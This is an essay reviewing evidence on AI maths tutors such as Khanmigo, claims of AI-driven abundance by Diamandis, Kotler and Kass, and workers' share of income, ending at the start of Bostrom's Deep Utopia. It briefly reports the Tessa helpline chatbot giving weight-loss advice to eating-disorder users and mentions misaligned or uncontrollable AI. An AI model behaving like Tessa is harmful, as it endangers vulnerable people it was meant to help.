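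Bloom took his figure from experiments by two of his doctoral students, in which children studied a new topic for about three weeks and then took a test on it. The tutored children also had to correct their mistakes before moving on, a method called mastery learning. In the same experiments, mastery learning raised scores by about one standard deviation in classes of around 30, so perhaps half of the famous effect did not require a tutor. Watters (2026), a historian of education technology, calls the result "utterly un-replicated" in her post *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too If It Weren't*.

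Later trials found that tutoring works, but with much smaller gains than Bloom reported. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average effect of tutoring programmes at roughly 0.3 SD, enough to move an average student to the 62nd percentile. That is one of the largest gains from any change schools have tried, though it is less than a sixth of Bloom's figure. Intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per student per year. Khan is right that tutoring helps and that most schools cannot afford it, but his book greatly exaggerates how much an affordable version could achieve.

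### Questions instead of answers

OpenAI gave Khan Academy early access to GPT-4 in 2022, and the nonprofit used it to build Khanmigo, a chatbot it launched in March 2023. In a TED talk that year, Khan predicted "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen".

An ordinary chatbot will do a student's homework. Khan Academy set up Khanmigo to withhold answers and reply with hints and questions about the problem on the screen. Oreopoulos and Low give examples from real conversations, altered slightly to protect the students. In one, a student had written 48 as the area of a triangle, and Khanmigo asked how the student got that answer. The student had multiplied 6 by 8. Khanmigo replied that this gave the area of a rectangle and asked what to do next for a triangle, leaving the student to work out that the answer had to be halved.

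This is good teaching if the student cooperates. Another student told Khanmigo "just give me it", because the answer had already been marked wrong and there was no point in trying again.

### The argument over the book

Bailey and Warner debated Khan's vision in *AI Tutors* (2025), published in the magazine Education Next. John Bailey, of the American Enterprise Institute think tank, thought the vision was already becoming real. He wrote that AI gives people expertise, while books and the internet gave them information, and that models were improving so quickly that complaints about the chatbots of 2023 would soon be out of date.

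Bailey cited several trials. In Ghana, students who used an AI maths tutor on WhatsApp for an hour a week gained the equivalent of an extra year of learning, for about $5 each. At Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues gave undergraduates one physics lesson in a well-designed class and another with an AI tutor, in random order. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) reported that gains on a test straight after the lesson were about twice as large with the tutor.

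In both places, however, somebody made sure that students used the tutor. The Ghanaian students had two sessions a week at school. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, points out that the Harvard researchers scheduled the tutoring sessions and supervised them over Zoom.

Bailey also mentioned a more worrying trial. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey help from GPT-4 while they practised maths. Students with an unrestricted chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without one, and students with a version designed to tutor them solved 127% more. On a later exam without AI, the students who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm, which supports Khan's decision to withhold answers. But its users' lead in practice had also disappeared by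 the exam, so doing well with an AI tutor is poor evidence of learning.

John Warner, a former writing teacher, argued the other side. He described Khanmigo as the latest in a century of teaching machines, from a 1920s device that rewarded correct answers with candy to a tutoring project that IBM abandoned in 2017 after five years. All of them, he wrote, assess what a student knows, choose the next exercise, make the student do it and measure the result. He expected this approach to fail at making the student do the exercise.

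Researchers call this the five-percent problem, because only about one student in twenty uses such software as much as its makers recommend. Khan's book quotes a study that is an example of this, though he does not present it as one. Students in the study who practised on Khan Academy for at least 30 minutes a week beat their projected progress by 26% to 38%. Bilbro (2025) looked up the study for *Con Academy*, a hostile review in the Hedgehog Review, and found that 18,009 of its 329,957 students had practised that much. Bilbro suspects that these students would have done well with any extra work.

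Bilbro thinks students mainly lack adults who know them and can persuade them to do hard thinking. As evidence against Khan, he uses Khan's own story, in which Khan could telephone his aunt when one of the cousins missed a lesson. Bilbro's accusation that Khan used AI to write part of the book is less convincing. It relies on detection software that rated one paragraph 100% machine-made, but such software often makes mistakes, and a person could have written the paragraph even if it is dull.

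Warner noted that Khan could hardly have had evidence either way. Khanmigo's trial version came out in March 2023 and Khan's book in May 2024, which left almost no time to study how students used the tutor.

### Two years in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low supplied that evidence in August 2026. They worked with 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, where students who were behind in maths already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy exercises matched to each student's level. These students could open Khanmigo with one click. Students in the other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the schools included other maths software but no chatbot. Both groups took the same standardized test each term.

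Over the two school years, being in a chosen grade raised scores by about 0.06 SD a year. The gain was 0.02 SD in the first year, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.08 SD in the second, when students practised more. A gain of 0.06 to 0.08 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd or 53rd.

Those averages include students who improved enough to leave the remedial classes, about two in five by the end. To estimate the effect of taking part for a whole year, Oreopoulos and Low divided the second year's gain by the share of terms students had spent in the programme, which was about 0.6. This gives 0.14 SD, enough to move a median student to the 56th percentile. The calculation assumes that students got nothing from the programme after they left. If they kept some of the benefit, the true figure is lower.

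The researchers also had records of 100,017 exercise sessions from the second year. Of the students they tracked, 96% wrote to Khanmigo at least once that year. But the median student did so on only one practice day in three, and in only 17% of the sessions that included a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful. Most of the messages had little content.

| What students sent | Share of messages |
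|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A question about the maths, or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

A student who gave a bare answer wasn't necessarily slacking, since Khanmigo's questions invite short replies. But only about one message in seven resembled the kind of conversation Khan had in mind.

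Warner was right about the tutor, but only partly right about the software. Students in the chosen grades averaged 30 minutes of practice a week because their schools set aside time for it and a teacher was in the room. In the study Khan quotes, one student in twenty practiced that much. It is much easier for a school to have a struggling student do exercises than to make that student ask for help.

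### Was it the tutor or the practice?

Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, wrote that Khan Academy appeared to help in the trial but that Khanmigo "didn't add anything". The trial cannot fully show that Khanmigo added nothing, because no group used Khan Academy without it. The researchers had to compare their results with earlier estimates of Khan Academy's effect alone.

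In the trial, ten hours of practice raised scores by about 0.07 SD. This is fairly close to the results of an earlier study of Khan Academy without the chatbot, which used the same test and estimated that ten hours raised scores by 0.05 SD in a typical classroom and 0.09 SD in classrooms where students mastered the most skills per hour of practice. Khanmigo could have added a little, especially since weaker students gained less than average in the earlier study. But the true effect in the trial could plausibly be anywhere from zero to twice the estimate.

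Oreopoulos and Low found that, among students who had Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills each week made more progress. After accounting for this, they found no additional progress among students who chatted more with Khanmigo. Keener students may do more of everything, so this doesn't prove that mastering more skills caused the progress. But it fits Bloom's original experiments, where mastery learning produced much of the gain without a tutor.

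A companion experiment in the same district tested the AI separately. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students to practise maths on another platform, either with AI help or with only the ordinary software. AI help looked most promising where students had to master each exercise before moving on. On a later test, that group's gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material the students had practised.

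Even if the practice produced the whole gain, the programme was good value. The licence cost about $15 per student per year, and the schools were already paying the teachers. If human tutoring costs $3,000 and produces a gain of 0.3 SD, it achieves about four times as much as the second year of this programme at 200 times the price. A district that cannot afford tutors would do well to buy the software, although it would be paying mainly for maths exercises.

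### Students who had a choice

University students are older and have chosen to study, so they might make better use of a tutor. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave some of 334 students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam with rewards for good results. The tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD. Students who could use it throughout did better than those who first had to read alone, nearly the opposite of what happened in Turkey. The rewards may explain the difference, because they gave students a reason to learn the material, not just finish the exercises.

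A much larger trial at the University of Maryland seemed to find serious harm. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reported in October 2026 on 2,379 students and 30 instructors. In the autumn of 2025, the researchers randomly chose half the instructors to add an AI study assistant to their course websites. Students in those courses got final grades 0.29 standard deviations lower than students in similar courses without it, and 0.37 standard deviations lower when the researchers compared only sections of the same course. They also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

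The harm is hard to believe because only about 15% of the students who had the assistant tried it even once, as Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* For that 15% to have caused the whole 0.29 SD drop, their grades would have had to fall by nearly two standard deviations, about as much as Bloom found that tutoring raised them. With only 30 instructors, chance differences in teaching or marking are a likelier explanation. The official assistant may also have encouraged students to use other chatbots, which the researchers could not observe.

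The assistant also did little tutoring. Only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards an answer instead of supplying one, and fewer than 1% of requests asked for feedback on the student's own work. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, Palmer (2026) quotes Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and one of the study's authors, as saying "We don't have clear findings from the study". The university has put off giving the assistant to everyone, which is sensible given the low demand.

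| Result | Effect | An average student would move from the 50th percentile to |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom's claim for human tutors, 1984 | +2 SD | 98th |
| Human tutoring programmes, average of trials | +0.3 SD | 62nd |
| AI tutor before a rewarded exam (Fischer and colleagues) | +0.23 SD | 59th |
| Khan Academy with Khanmigo, implied by a full year of taking part | +0.14 SD | 56th |
| Khan Academy with Khanmigo, all assigned students, per year | +0.06 to +0.08 SD | 52nd to 53rd |
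| AI assistant at Maryland, sections of the same course | −0.37 SD | 36th |

These studies used different tests over different lengths of time, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between Bloom's figure and the others is too big to be explained by differences in method.

Low use is common outside Maryland too. LA School Report describes a programme in which students were supposed to use an AI tutor for two half-hour sessions a week but averaged two minutes in one district and five in another. A more encouraging case is Goblins, a maths website that 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona could use in 2025–26. Teachers chose the problems, and students could speak to a cartoon of their own teacher in English or Spanish. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that half of the students solved at least two problems a week and scored 0.11 SD higher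 than similar students who used it less. But the researchers did not assign students at random, so the difference may exist only because keener students practise more.

### Khan's second thoughts

Khan had conceded much of this before the Tennessee results came out. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he told the education news site Chalkbeat in April 2026. The Star-Telegram reprinted the interview as *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compared Khanmigo to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to come over, though most never do. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, said that students "aren't great at asking questions well". Khan now describes AI as "part of the solution" and thinks the biggest gains will come from investing in "the human systems".

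Few writers of hopeful books admit so plainly that a forecast has gone wrong, and Khan deserves credit for it. He objected when people took him to mean that AI tutoring had failed. He replied in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that he was talking only about the first version, and that Khanmigo "behaved like a human tutor" for students who engaged with it. Oreopoulos similarly told Chalkbeat that the technology is "ready to go" for a keen student, but that most students do not use it that way. This defence is awkward for Khan because keen students were always the easier ones to help, and he had promised a tutor to every child, including those whose families could not provide one.

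Khan was less careful with the trial itself. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he gives the smaller figures but asks readers to "anchor on" 0.14 SD. He says the researchers got this figure when they "isolated only the students who stayed" in the programme for the whole second year, but they got it by scaling up the average for all students. They warn against comparing only the students who stayed, because students leave once they catch up, so the comparison would omit the programme's successes. When they ran that comparison as a check, the gain per term was 0.039 SD, compared with 0.040 SD for all students.

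Khan is more convincing when he says that the programme had tough competition, since most of the comparison schools used other maths software. He also mentions a gain of 0.45 standard deviations from a trial in India. According to Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, students in that trial used the software under supervision in school, so it too suggests that adult supervision matters a great deal.

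Khan Academy has now redesigned Khanmigo to work within its exercises. If a student asks for help before trying a problem, the new version offers little more than a hint and some encouragement. After a wrong answer, it offers, without being asked, to work through the problem. Khan also plans to count a corrected answer towards finishing the exercise if the student worked on it with Khanmigo, which would give students a reason to accept the help. Schools can turn the chatbot off.

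Watters says this forces an unwanted product on children: "Don't want it? *Too bad.*" But children would skip a good deal of schoolwork if they could, and some of it is good for them. The Tennessee trial gives a better reason for doubt. In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically soon after the page loaded, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. The redesign goes further, and the companion experiment gives some reason to hope it will work better, but nobody has yet published a trial of the redesign.

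### Khan on AI's wider dangers

*Brave New Words* is mostly about schools, but Khan also argues against slowing AI down. Bilbro quotes him as saying that "the countermeasure for every risk is not slowing down". Khan wants people who favour liberty to have better AI than people who favour "chaos and despotism". He acknowledges the harm from surveillance, deepfakes and social media, but argues that people faced the same dangers to their personal data before generative AI.

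Bilbro objects that Khan never makes clear how to ensure that only the right people have the best AI. Khan's answer also covers only the danger from bad people. If an AI is misaligned, its makers' love of liberty does not help, and giving them a more powerful one could make matters worse. Garlikov accepts Khan's main claim about tutoring and agrees that most problems with AI are old human problems on a larger scale, but he thinks the scale matters. He writes that destroying things is generally easier than building them, so a technology that multiplies both will increase the harm more than the good.

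Khan does not regret releasing Khanmigo before he knew whether it worked. He told Barshay that it had done "no harm" and had "allowed us to learn". Hoffman would call this iterative deployment. It is a reasonable defence for a maths tutor, because the students in Tennessee did slightly better than their schoolmates, and the worst outcome for most of them was having a chatbot they could ignore.

The Turkish trial fits less well with the expectation that users will find a technology's faults. According to Bilbro, the students with unrestricted chatbots felt better about their understanding of maths while learning less of it, so they had no reason to complain. The researchers discovered the harm only by taking the chatbot away and comparing the students' exam results with those of classmates who had never used it.

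## Is an age of abundance arriving, and who would share in it?

Khan promised that AI would make good tutoring cheap enough for everyone. Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler expect it to do the same for nearly everything people need. They open *We Are as Gods* (2026) with quotations from nine technology leaders who share that hope, including Elon Musk, who looks forward to a future "where there is no poverty".

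Abundance here means that technology makes goods and services so cheap that scarcity largely ends. Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's *Abundance* (2025) is instead about why American governments have made it so hard to build housing and clean energy, and how to reform them. Klein and Thompson want the country to build more of what it lacks, and their argument does not depend on remarkable advances in AI.

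### Eighty-three miracles

Diamandis and Kotler call a technology exponential if it regularly doubles in performance while its price falls. They argue that once engineers can express a technology in computer code, it improves along with computing, and that several such technologies combined improve faster still. They count 83 miracles in the Old Testament, sort them into ten kinds and list modern equivalents for each. Some matches are generous, such as cryonics for resurrection, since nobody has yet revived a frozen person.

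Diamandis and Kotler's main example is PRIMA, an eye implant from the company of Max Hodak, the entrepreneur who argued in November against a ban on AI training. A chip two millimetres across replaces dead light-sensing cells at the back of the eye, and a pair of glasses sends it images in infrared light. They write that all 32 people in a European trial gained 23 letters on an eye chart. The implant is a real achievement, but 23 letters was the average gain, and 26 of the 32 improved by a meaningful amount, according to the results published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in October 2025.

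Diamandis shortens the timeline further in a newsletter that a blogger condensed as *Peter Diamandis States We Are Gods But Just Don't Know It!* (2026). In that version, a blind man walks into a hospital and walks out eighty minutes later able to see faces. The operation alone takes eighty minutes, and patients then wait weeks for doctors to switch the device on and spend months learning to use it.

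The book's broader evidence is an appendix of charts. Diamandis (2026) presents similar charts under the title "Proof of Abundance" in *The Exponential World Ahead*, a set of slides for a talk. Extreme poverty fell from 80% of humanity in 1820 to 10% in 2018, and the share of children who die before age five fell from 42% in 1800 to less than 5% in 2023. At the book's launch, Diamandis added examples of falling prices in *Proof of Abundance… And How to Survive It*. A lithium battery that cost $10,000 in 1991 now costs less than $100 (he leaves out the unit, but the figures roughly fit a kilowatt-hour of storage), and two-carat laboratory diamonds are 80% cheaper than in January 2020.

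### Two charts against current data

The poverty chart is well supported. In June 2025 the World Bank raised its line for extreme poverty from $2.15 to $3 a day and still estimated that only about 10% of people, roughly 808 million, would fall below it that year. Kotler and Diamandis even understate the trend in *Technology Solved Scarcity*, writing that more than 200 million people have escaped extreme poverty over the past two decades. The World Bank's figures imply well over half a billion.

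Still, much of that fall happened in China and other fast-growing Asian countries, and nearly all of it before ChatGPT existed. Extremely poor people increasingly live in African countries where income per person has hardly grown. Max Roser, founder of the site that supplied the chart, warned in 2025 that on current trends the number of extremely poor people would stop falling around 2030 and then rise.

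The smartphone figures are wrong. On the slide, Diamandis says 6.92 billion people, or 86% of the world, have a smartphone, and in their summary of the book he and Kotler say more than seven billion do. They also write that about 5.5 billion people were online by 2025. If both numbers were right, some 1.5 billion people would own a smartphone and never use the internet. About 1.3 billion people are younger than ten, so seven billion owners would have to include practically everyone older than that.

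The most likely explanation is that somebody counted subscriptions as people, since many users have more than one. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, estimated in 2023 that 4.3 billion people owned a smartphone, just over half the world. That is still extraordinary growth from about one billion in 2012. But the mistake counts as owners roughly two billion people who may not have a smartphone. They are mostly the poorest, the people it is most important to count correctly when claiming that abundance is shared.

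A third chart shows a growing share of people living in democracies, according to Claus Volko, who reviewed the book favourably on a blog. This trend matters for who gets a say in sharing the gains. It holds over two centuries, but the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which rates countries' political systems, found in its 2025 report that 72% of people lived under autocracies, the highest share since 1978. Part of the increase comes from V-Dem's decision to stop classing India as a democracy, which many Indians would dispute.

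### Training the brain for plenty

Diamandis and Kotler do not think abundance is enough, and they devote a chapter to "The Dark Side of Abundance", with its own appendix of charts. BIEN's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Basic Income (BI)* (2026), a short review from a network that promotes basic income, quotes their description of AI that improves itself until progress is "beyond comprehension or control".

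The book also retells John Calhoun's Universe 25 experiment, in which mice with plenty of food and no predators multiplied and then stopped breeding. Danaylov (2026), in *Steven Kotler on We Are As Gods*, attributes the collapse to a lack of challenge and meaning. He describes the mice as having unlimited space, but about 2,200 of them lived in a pen less than three metres square. Crowding explains the collapse at least as well, so the experiment is poor evidence about how abundance affects people.

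The authors' mental exercises assume that the brain is a prediction machine. When the world changes faster than people can update their expectations, people make more wrong predictions. Their attention narrows, decisions tire them and eventually they burn out. Kotler calls this "exponential leadership syndrome". His remedy starts with curiosity, which lets people take in something new without treating it as a threat. He then recommends methods for separating truth from noise, such as the scientific method and journalistic fact-checking. The last step is collaboration, and he believes that neuroscience has made large-scale cooperation "a trainable capability".

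This may well help an overworked manager, but it is much less useful against conflicts of interest. If calm, curious people ran two rival AI companies, each would still have reason to fear that the other would release its model first. Kotler's example of cooperation is the COVID vaccine, and scientists did share the virus's genome across borders within days. But rich countries bought most of the early doses, and by the start of 2022 only about one person in ten in low-income countries had received any. More empathy might have helped, but the immediate problem was that other buyers had signed contracts first.

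### What past progress can tell

In *The Next Renaissance*, Kass (2026) offers a more careful version of the same hope. His first chapters name the conditions for a good future, including safety, governance and enough electricity. He also lists harms AI may cause, from misaligned superintelligence to people who stop thinking for themselves. Kass, who studied history at Berkeley before working in AI, draws his confidence from the past. He believes that "today is the best day ever to be born", and compares progress to a gondola that sways in the wind while it climbs a mountain.

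Both books attribute the public's pessimism to biology. They argue that people descend from ancestors who assumed that a rustle in the grass was a predator, and that news organisations profit from the resulting taste for bad news. Kotler cites decent evidence for this from a 2023 analysis of more than 100,000 headline versions from Upworthy, a site that specialises in uplifting stories. Each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2% to 3%.

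A bias towards bad news can explain why people worry too much on average, but not which worries are mistaken. Kass is struck that up to 70% of people in some rich countries expect their children to be worse off than they are, and he treats this as a failure to notice progress. But the Pew survey he cites asked about the next generation's finances in the respondent's own country. A fall in the world's death rate, though very good news, has little bearing on whether a young German will be able to afford a flat.

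The long-term trends are real and very large. If children still died as often as they did in the past, more than 60 million would die every year, according to Our World in Data. The site concludes that "it is possible to change the world", which is a weaker claim than Kass's that progress is "always trending upward". Smallpox disappeared because health workers spent years tracking down cases and vaccinating people around them. Because they took the danger seriously, their success is a poor reason to tell people to worry less.

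The argument is weakest for dangers that have never occurred. Kass writes that humanity has met one crisis after another and found ways to advance, and gives as an example the Black Death, which killed nearly half of Europe and was followed by the Renaissance. That recovery was possible because the other half survived. Nobody would be left to record a catastrophe that killed everyone, so any living historian would find a run of recoveries, whether the risk had been small or large.

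A record of survival can prove little about the risks people faced. If the chance of a full-scale nuclear war had been 1% in each of the past 80 years, the chance of getting through all of them without one would have been 0.99^80, or about 45%. People could have faced that risk and survived by luck. They have no years of experience with an AI more capable than its makers.

Diamandis rejects arguments from the past when they count against him. In *Big Ideas 2026*, he says people who doubt forecasts of explosive economic growth are "anchoring" on 125 years of experience and are "catastrophically wrong about the future". He may be right that AI will break the old pattern of growth. But if the coming decade will be that different from the last 125 years, the fall in poverty over those years is also a poor guide to the coming decade.

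### Plenty is not the same as shared plenty

Even if AI makes an economy much more productive, as the optimists expect, workers could end up with less. For example, an economy might produce 100 units a year and pay half of that to workers. If AI raises output by 20% but companies need less labour, the workers' share might fall to 40%, leaving them with 48 units instead of 50.

| | Before AI | With AI | With AI and a transfer of 2 units |
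|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Workers' total pay, including any transfer | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| Owners' income, after any transfer | 50 | 72 | 70 |

In this invented example, output rises by 20% but labour's share of it falls, so total pay drops by 4% while owners' income rises by 44%. Output would have to rise by 25% just to keep pay where it was. A small enough fall in labour's share would leave workers better off. The example shows only that growth alone does not guarantee higher pay.

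Diamandis concedes in his launch essay that technology creates abundance but institutions "decide who captures it", and he asks whether people have the wisdom to build such institutions. A few lines later, though, he writes that the only question is whether the reader can see the abundance, which shifts the focus from who gets it back to the reader's attitude.

The book's advice to taxi drivers has the same fault. According to a Goodreads reviewer called Paul, Diamandis and Kotler tell drivers not to fear self-driving cars but to buy one and let it earn money for them. Paul replies that investors with billions of dollars can do this more efficiently. He is right. Also, if a car earns more than it costs, people will keep buying such cars until the extra profit disappears. A driver who could afford the car at all would go from selling a skill to owning one small asset that anyone with money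 could own.

Kass gives the problem more attention, including a chapter section on distribution. In an interview for McKinsey's *Author Talks*, he calls fears about jobs "terribly overblown" for the economy as a whole, and says people face a crisis of identity, not of employment. He expects politicians to protect some jobs while companies automate others, and thinks the resulting resentment will make the next 20 years tricky. Like Mollick, he worries that beginners may lose the dull work that teaches them a profession. But his main reassurance is that "if we automate most work, something good will happen", and he compares displaced workers to small farmers, whose ruin let industrial farming feed far more people. The comparison accounts for the benefit to consumers but doesn't explain how displaced workers would earn a living.

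His account of the Black Death is a better guide to wages than his optimism. Surviving peasants won higher pay and more freedom, he explains, because so many workers had died that landlords had to compete for the rest. AI that can do most jobs would instead make labour plentiful, so by the same reasoning workers would lose bargaining power.

### The American economy in late 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned in the economy. In December, the International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* that 2026 was on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share was below half.

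Despite that figure, the United States is not yet in the position of the workers in the table. If labour's share slips from 50% to 49.6%, output needs to grow by only 0.8% to keep total pay level, and the economy has been growing faster than that. Total pay is therefore probably still rising, though more slowly than the income of owners. AI is also an incomplete explanation for the decline, because the share was above 55% in 2000 and had fallen a long way before ChatGPT appeared. Economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies. The measure also counts chief executives as employees and leaves out most of what self-employed people earn.

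The evidence on jobs is more worrying. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in November in *1m+ missing jobs*, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, which fits Kass's worry about beginners.

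The researchers name AI as a possible cause. It can hardly have started the decline, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was less than five months old and few companies had reorganised any work around it. Interest rates had risen sharply, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. AI may have taken over as a cause since then, but a comparison with an old trend cannot separate its effect from those of interest rates and overhiring, or show that the old trend would have continued.

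Diamandis is more optimistic about jobs. He wrote in April that AI had created 640,000 American jobs between 2023 and 2025, and added, "Not replacing jobs. Creating jobs." A count of new jobs cannot show that AI is not replacing jobs, because it leaves out the jobs that AI removed or that employers decided not to fill. One of his own slides that month was titled "AI is Hitting Youth the Hardest".

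If abundance had arrived, it should also show up in productivity, or output per hour of work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that nonfarm business productivity was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. At that rate, productivity would take about 33 years to double. Diamandis's slides include Musk's prediction that economic growth will exceed 10% within 12 to 18 months and reach triple digits within five years. The first deadline has not passed, but the economy would have to grow far faster to meet it.

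In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when the related rise in share prices was included. Most of the money spent on building goes on imports. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". So far, most of AI's measurable contribution to the economy has come from building its infrastructure rather than from using it.

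None of these figures rules out a later surge. Companies took decades to rearrange their factories around electric motors, and early AI models were much worse than those of 2026. Official statistics also miss some benefits, such as better answers from a free chatbot. Nobody can observe an America without AI for comparison, so the same productivity figure could reflect a sizeable gain from AI offset by other problems, or no gain at all. These figures therefore don't prove that abundance has arrived or that AI has impoverished workers.

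### Who decides what the machines are for?

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that the promise of abundance already serves employers, whether or not it comes true. A manager who believes a machine can do a job, or who can persuade staff that it will, can more easily cut pay or refuse a union. One of their examples is the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, which announced in 2023 that it would close its helpline, soon after the staff had voted to unionise. It directed people to a chatbot called Tessa, but withdrew it within weeks after users reported that it had given them advice on losing weight.

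Bender and Hanna also write about the people who label data and screen disturbing material for AI companies, often for very low pay. A history of AI told from the founders' side can easily leave these workers out. Kass began his career in that business at CrowdFlower, which he describes as a builder of "human data-labeling infrastructure". He is proud that it helped relief workers map calls for help after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. A worker who did small online tasks for the company sued in 2012, alleging pay below the minimum wage, and CrowdFlower settled.

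Optimists hope that AI will bring a doctor and a tutor to people who have neither. Bender and Hanna's most serious objection is that governments and insurers may treat a chatbot as good enough for the poor and stop paying for human professionals, whom richer people will continue to see. Medical care and teaching could then reach more people while becoming more unequal.

The book is much less persuasive about what AI can do. Bender and Hanna describe language models as machines for extruding text, and expect many promises of automation to fail because the products are bad. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Claude Mythos finding a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, as Diamandis's slides report. But their argument about power does not depend on the products being bad, because a chatbot that can run a helpline gives the employer more leverage over the staff than Tessa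 did.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson accept that machines can raise productivity but reject the idea that higher productivity automatically raises wages. Employers hire more people only if an extra worker would bring in more money. A machine that replaces workers can raise the average output of those who remain while making an extra worker less useful. Technology tends to raise wages when it creates new tasks for people and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain.

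Britain's Industrial Revolution is their most important case. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages later caught up, helped by new industries such as the railways, by unions and by votes for working men. Kass reminds his readers that they are richer because machines took their ancestors' jobs. That is true, but sixty years is longer than a working life, and many of the weavers harmed by the change died before they could benefit from it.

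Diamandis and Kotler offer little to counter this. They include facial recognition and predictive policing in their list of miracles, under "Judgment", next to lie detectors. Kirkus Reviews noted their "sanguine treatment of surveillant data collection". The publisher's description of Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, reproduced by Bookpile, goes further and calls Silicon Valley's grand visions a "cynical power grab". Some of the people who hold those visions are plainly sincere, but that doesn't help people who end up worse off, so the critics would do better to leave motives aside.

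### Cheaper goods, free services and redistribution

The optimists can answer that living standards depend on prices as well as pay. Kass lists "Deflation" among AI's benefits on the slides for his book, and hopes that AI will bring down the American cost of living. But in the worked example, the 20% growth in output is already adjusted for prices, so the 4% cut in pay is a cut in what workers can buy. Falling prices would offset that cut only if the things workers buy get cheaper faster than other things, or if the official figures miss some of the improvement.

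The first condition is doubtful. American households spend about a third of their budgets on housing, and better chatbots do not create more land near good jobs. Klein and Thompson's kind of abundance would do more to lower rents than chatbots or cheap laboratory diamonds would.

Free services are stronger evidence of abundance. Diamandis and Kotler calculate that a modern smartphone contains technology that would once have cost $7.1 million, and conclude that nearly seven billion people have become multimillionaires. That conclusion is silly, because nobody can sell the phone for $7.1 million or feed a family with it. But a more sensible method also gives large numbers. In 2019 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers reported that the typical American would want about $17,500 a year to give up search engines. Hardly any of that value appears in GDP. A free medical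 adviser that worked could be worth more, especially to people who now see no doctor.

Redistribution is the optimists' best reply. In the example, owners gain 22 units and workers lose 2. The government could restore workers' pay by taking less than a tenth of the owners' gain, and the owners would still be 40% richer than before. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, discuss when a new technology can make some people better off and nobody worse off, and how policy can bring that about. If AI produces anything like the growth that Diamandis expects, there will be enough money to compensate workers.

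Some AI leaders support sharing the abundance. *From innovation to inequality* (White, 2025) points to Sam Altman's involvement in OpenResearch, which tested unconditional payments in Texas and Illinois. The researchers gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. People who received the larger sum worked a little over an hour less per week, so they still wanted to work.

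Donors funded that experiment, but a national scheme would need tax money. Giving every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of the country's output. Owners would have to give up nearly half of their gain in the worked example every year to cover it. Workers have usually won a larger share when employers needed their labour and politicians needed their votes. If AI ends employers' need for labour, workers will have to rely on their votes, so the country should agree on a tax while companies still need workers.

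## What would people live for if AI solved every problem?

If governments taxed the gains from AI and shared them well enough, nobody would need a job. Nick Bostrom begins *Deep Utopia* (2024) near that point and goes much further, imagining AI that does everything better than people can, including what they now do for themselves and their children. He asks whether life in such a world would be worth living. On the book's launch page, he compares humanity to a greyhound that finally catches the mechanical lure, and wonders what the dog would do with it.

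### Lectures, a fox and a space heater

Bostrom wrote the book as a kind of novel. An older version of himself gives a week of university lectures, with a chapter for each day. Students interrupt him, the lights fail and the auditorium's corporate sponsor keeps changing. Three friends, Kelvin, Tessius and Firafix, listen to the lectures and argue about them afterwards at the public baths.

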